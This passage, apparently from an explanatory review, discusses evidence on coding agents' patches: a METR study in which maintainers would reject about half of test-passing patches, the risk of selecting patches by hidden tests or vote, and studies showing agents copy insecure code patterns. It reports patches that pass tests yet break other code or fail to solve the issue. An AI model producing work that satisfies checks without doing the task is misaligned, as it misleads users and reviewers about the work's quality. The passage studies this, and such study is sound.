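After this adjustment, the maintainers would still not have merged about half of the patches that passed the tests. Judged by the maintainers' decisions, the models scored an average of 24 points lower than on the benchmark, or 35 points lower without the adjustment. Some objections concerned style or the project's conventions. Others were more serious, because the patch broke other code or didn't solve the reported problem, even though it had passed the tests.

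METR doesn't conclude that agents are unable to write acceptable patches. The agents had one attempt and couldn't respond to comments, whereas human developers usually revise their work after a review. The issues were old, and the maintainers couldn't run the projects' usual automatic checks. Newer models may also do better. On the other hand, METR told the maintainers to ignore missing tests, which helped the agents.

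A selector tuned to hidden tests may therefore pick the wrong patch, because two patches can both pass when only one fits the project. METR reviewed single attempts, so its data can't show whether choosing among several would raise the approval rate. A maintainer's written objections might be more useful than another ten attempts, because the agent could learn from them what to change.

### Security flaws that attempts share

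Functional tests rarely check for security flaws, so a patch with such a flaw can pass the tests, be chosen by vote from among the candidates, and satisfy the user.

Repeated attempts may not help, because every attempt starts from the same code. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (2026) compares the same tasks with different surrounding code. When agents wrote the server side of a web application next to unrelated insecure applications, their security score fell by 3.4% on average. In C and C++ projects, five agents all wrote much less secure code when similar code elsewhere in the project was insecure than when it was secure. The prompts didn't mention the existing code. If ten attempts copy the same unsafe pattern, a method that rewards agreement, such as PatchFusion, will tend to keep it.

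The evidence that reasoning makes code safer is indirect. *SecPI* (2026) trains reasoning models to consider security without being asked. In the traces of one of these models, QwQ-32B, better reasoning about security correlated with more secure code. Training that improved the reasoning also made the code more secure, which makes a causal link more plausible.

In *An Empirical Security Evaluation of LLM-Generated Cryptographic Rust Code* (2026), chain-of-thought prompts, which give a general instruction to reason, made encryption code significantly less likely to compile than a plain request did. This result doesn't show whether the programs that did compile were any safer.
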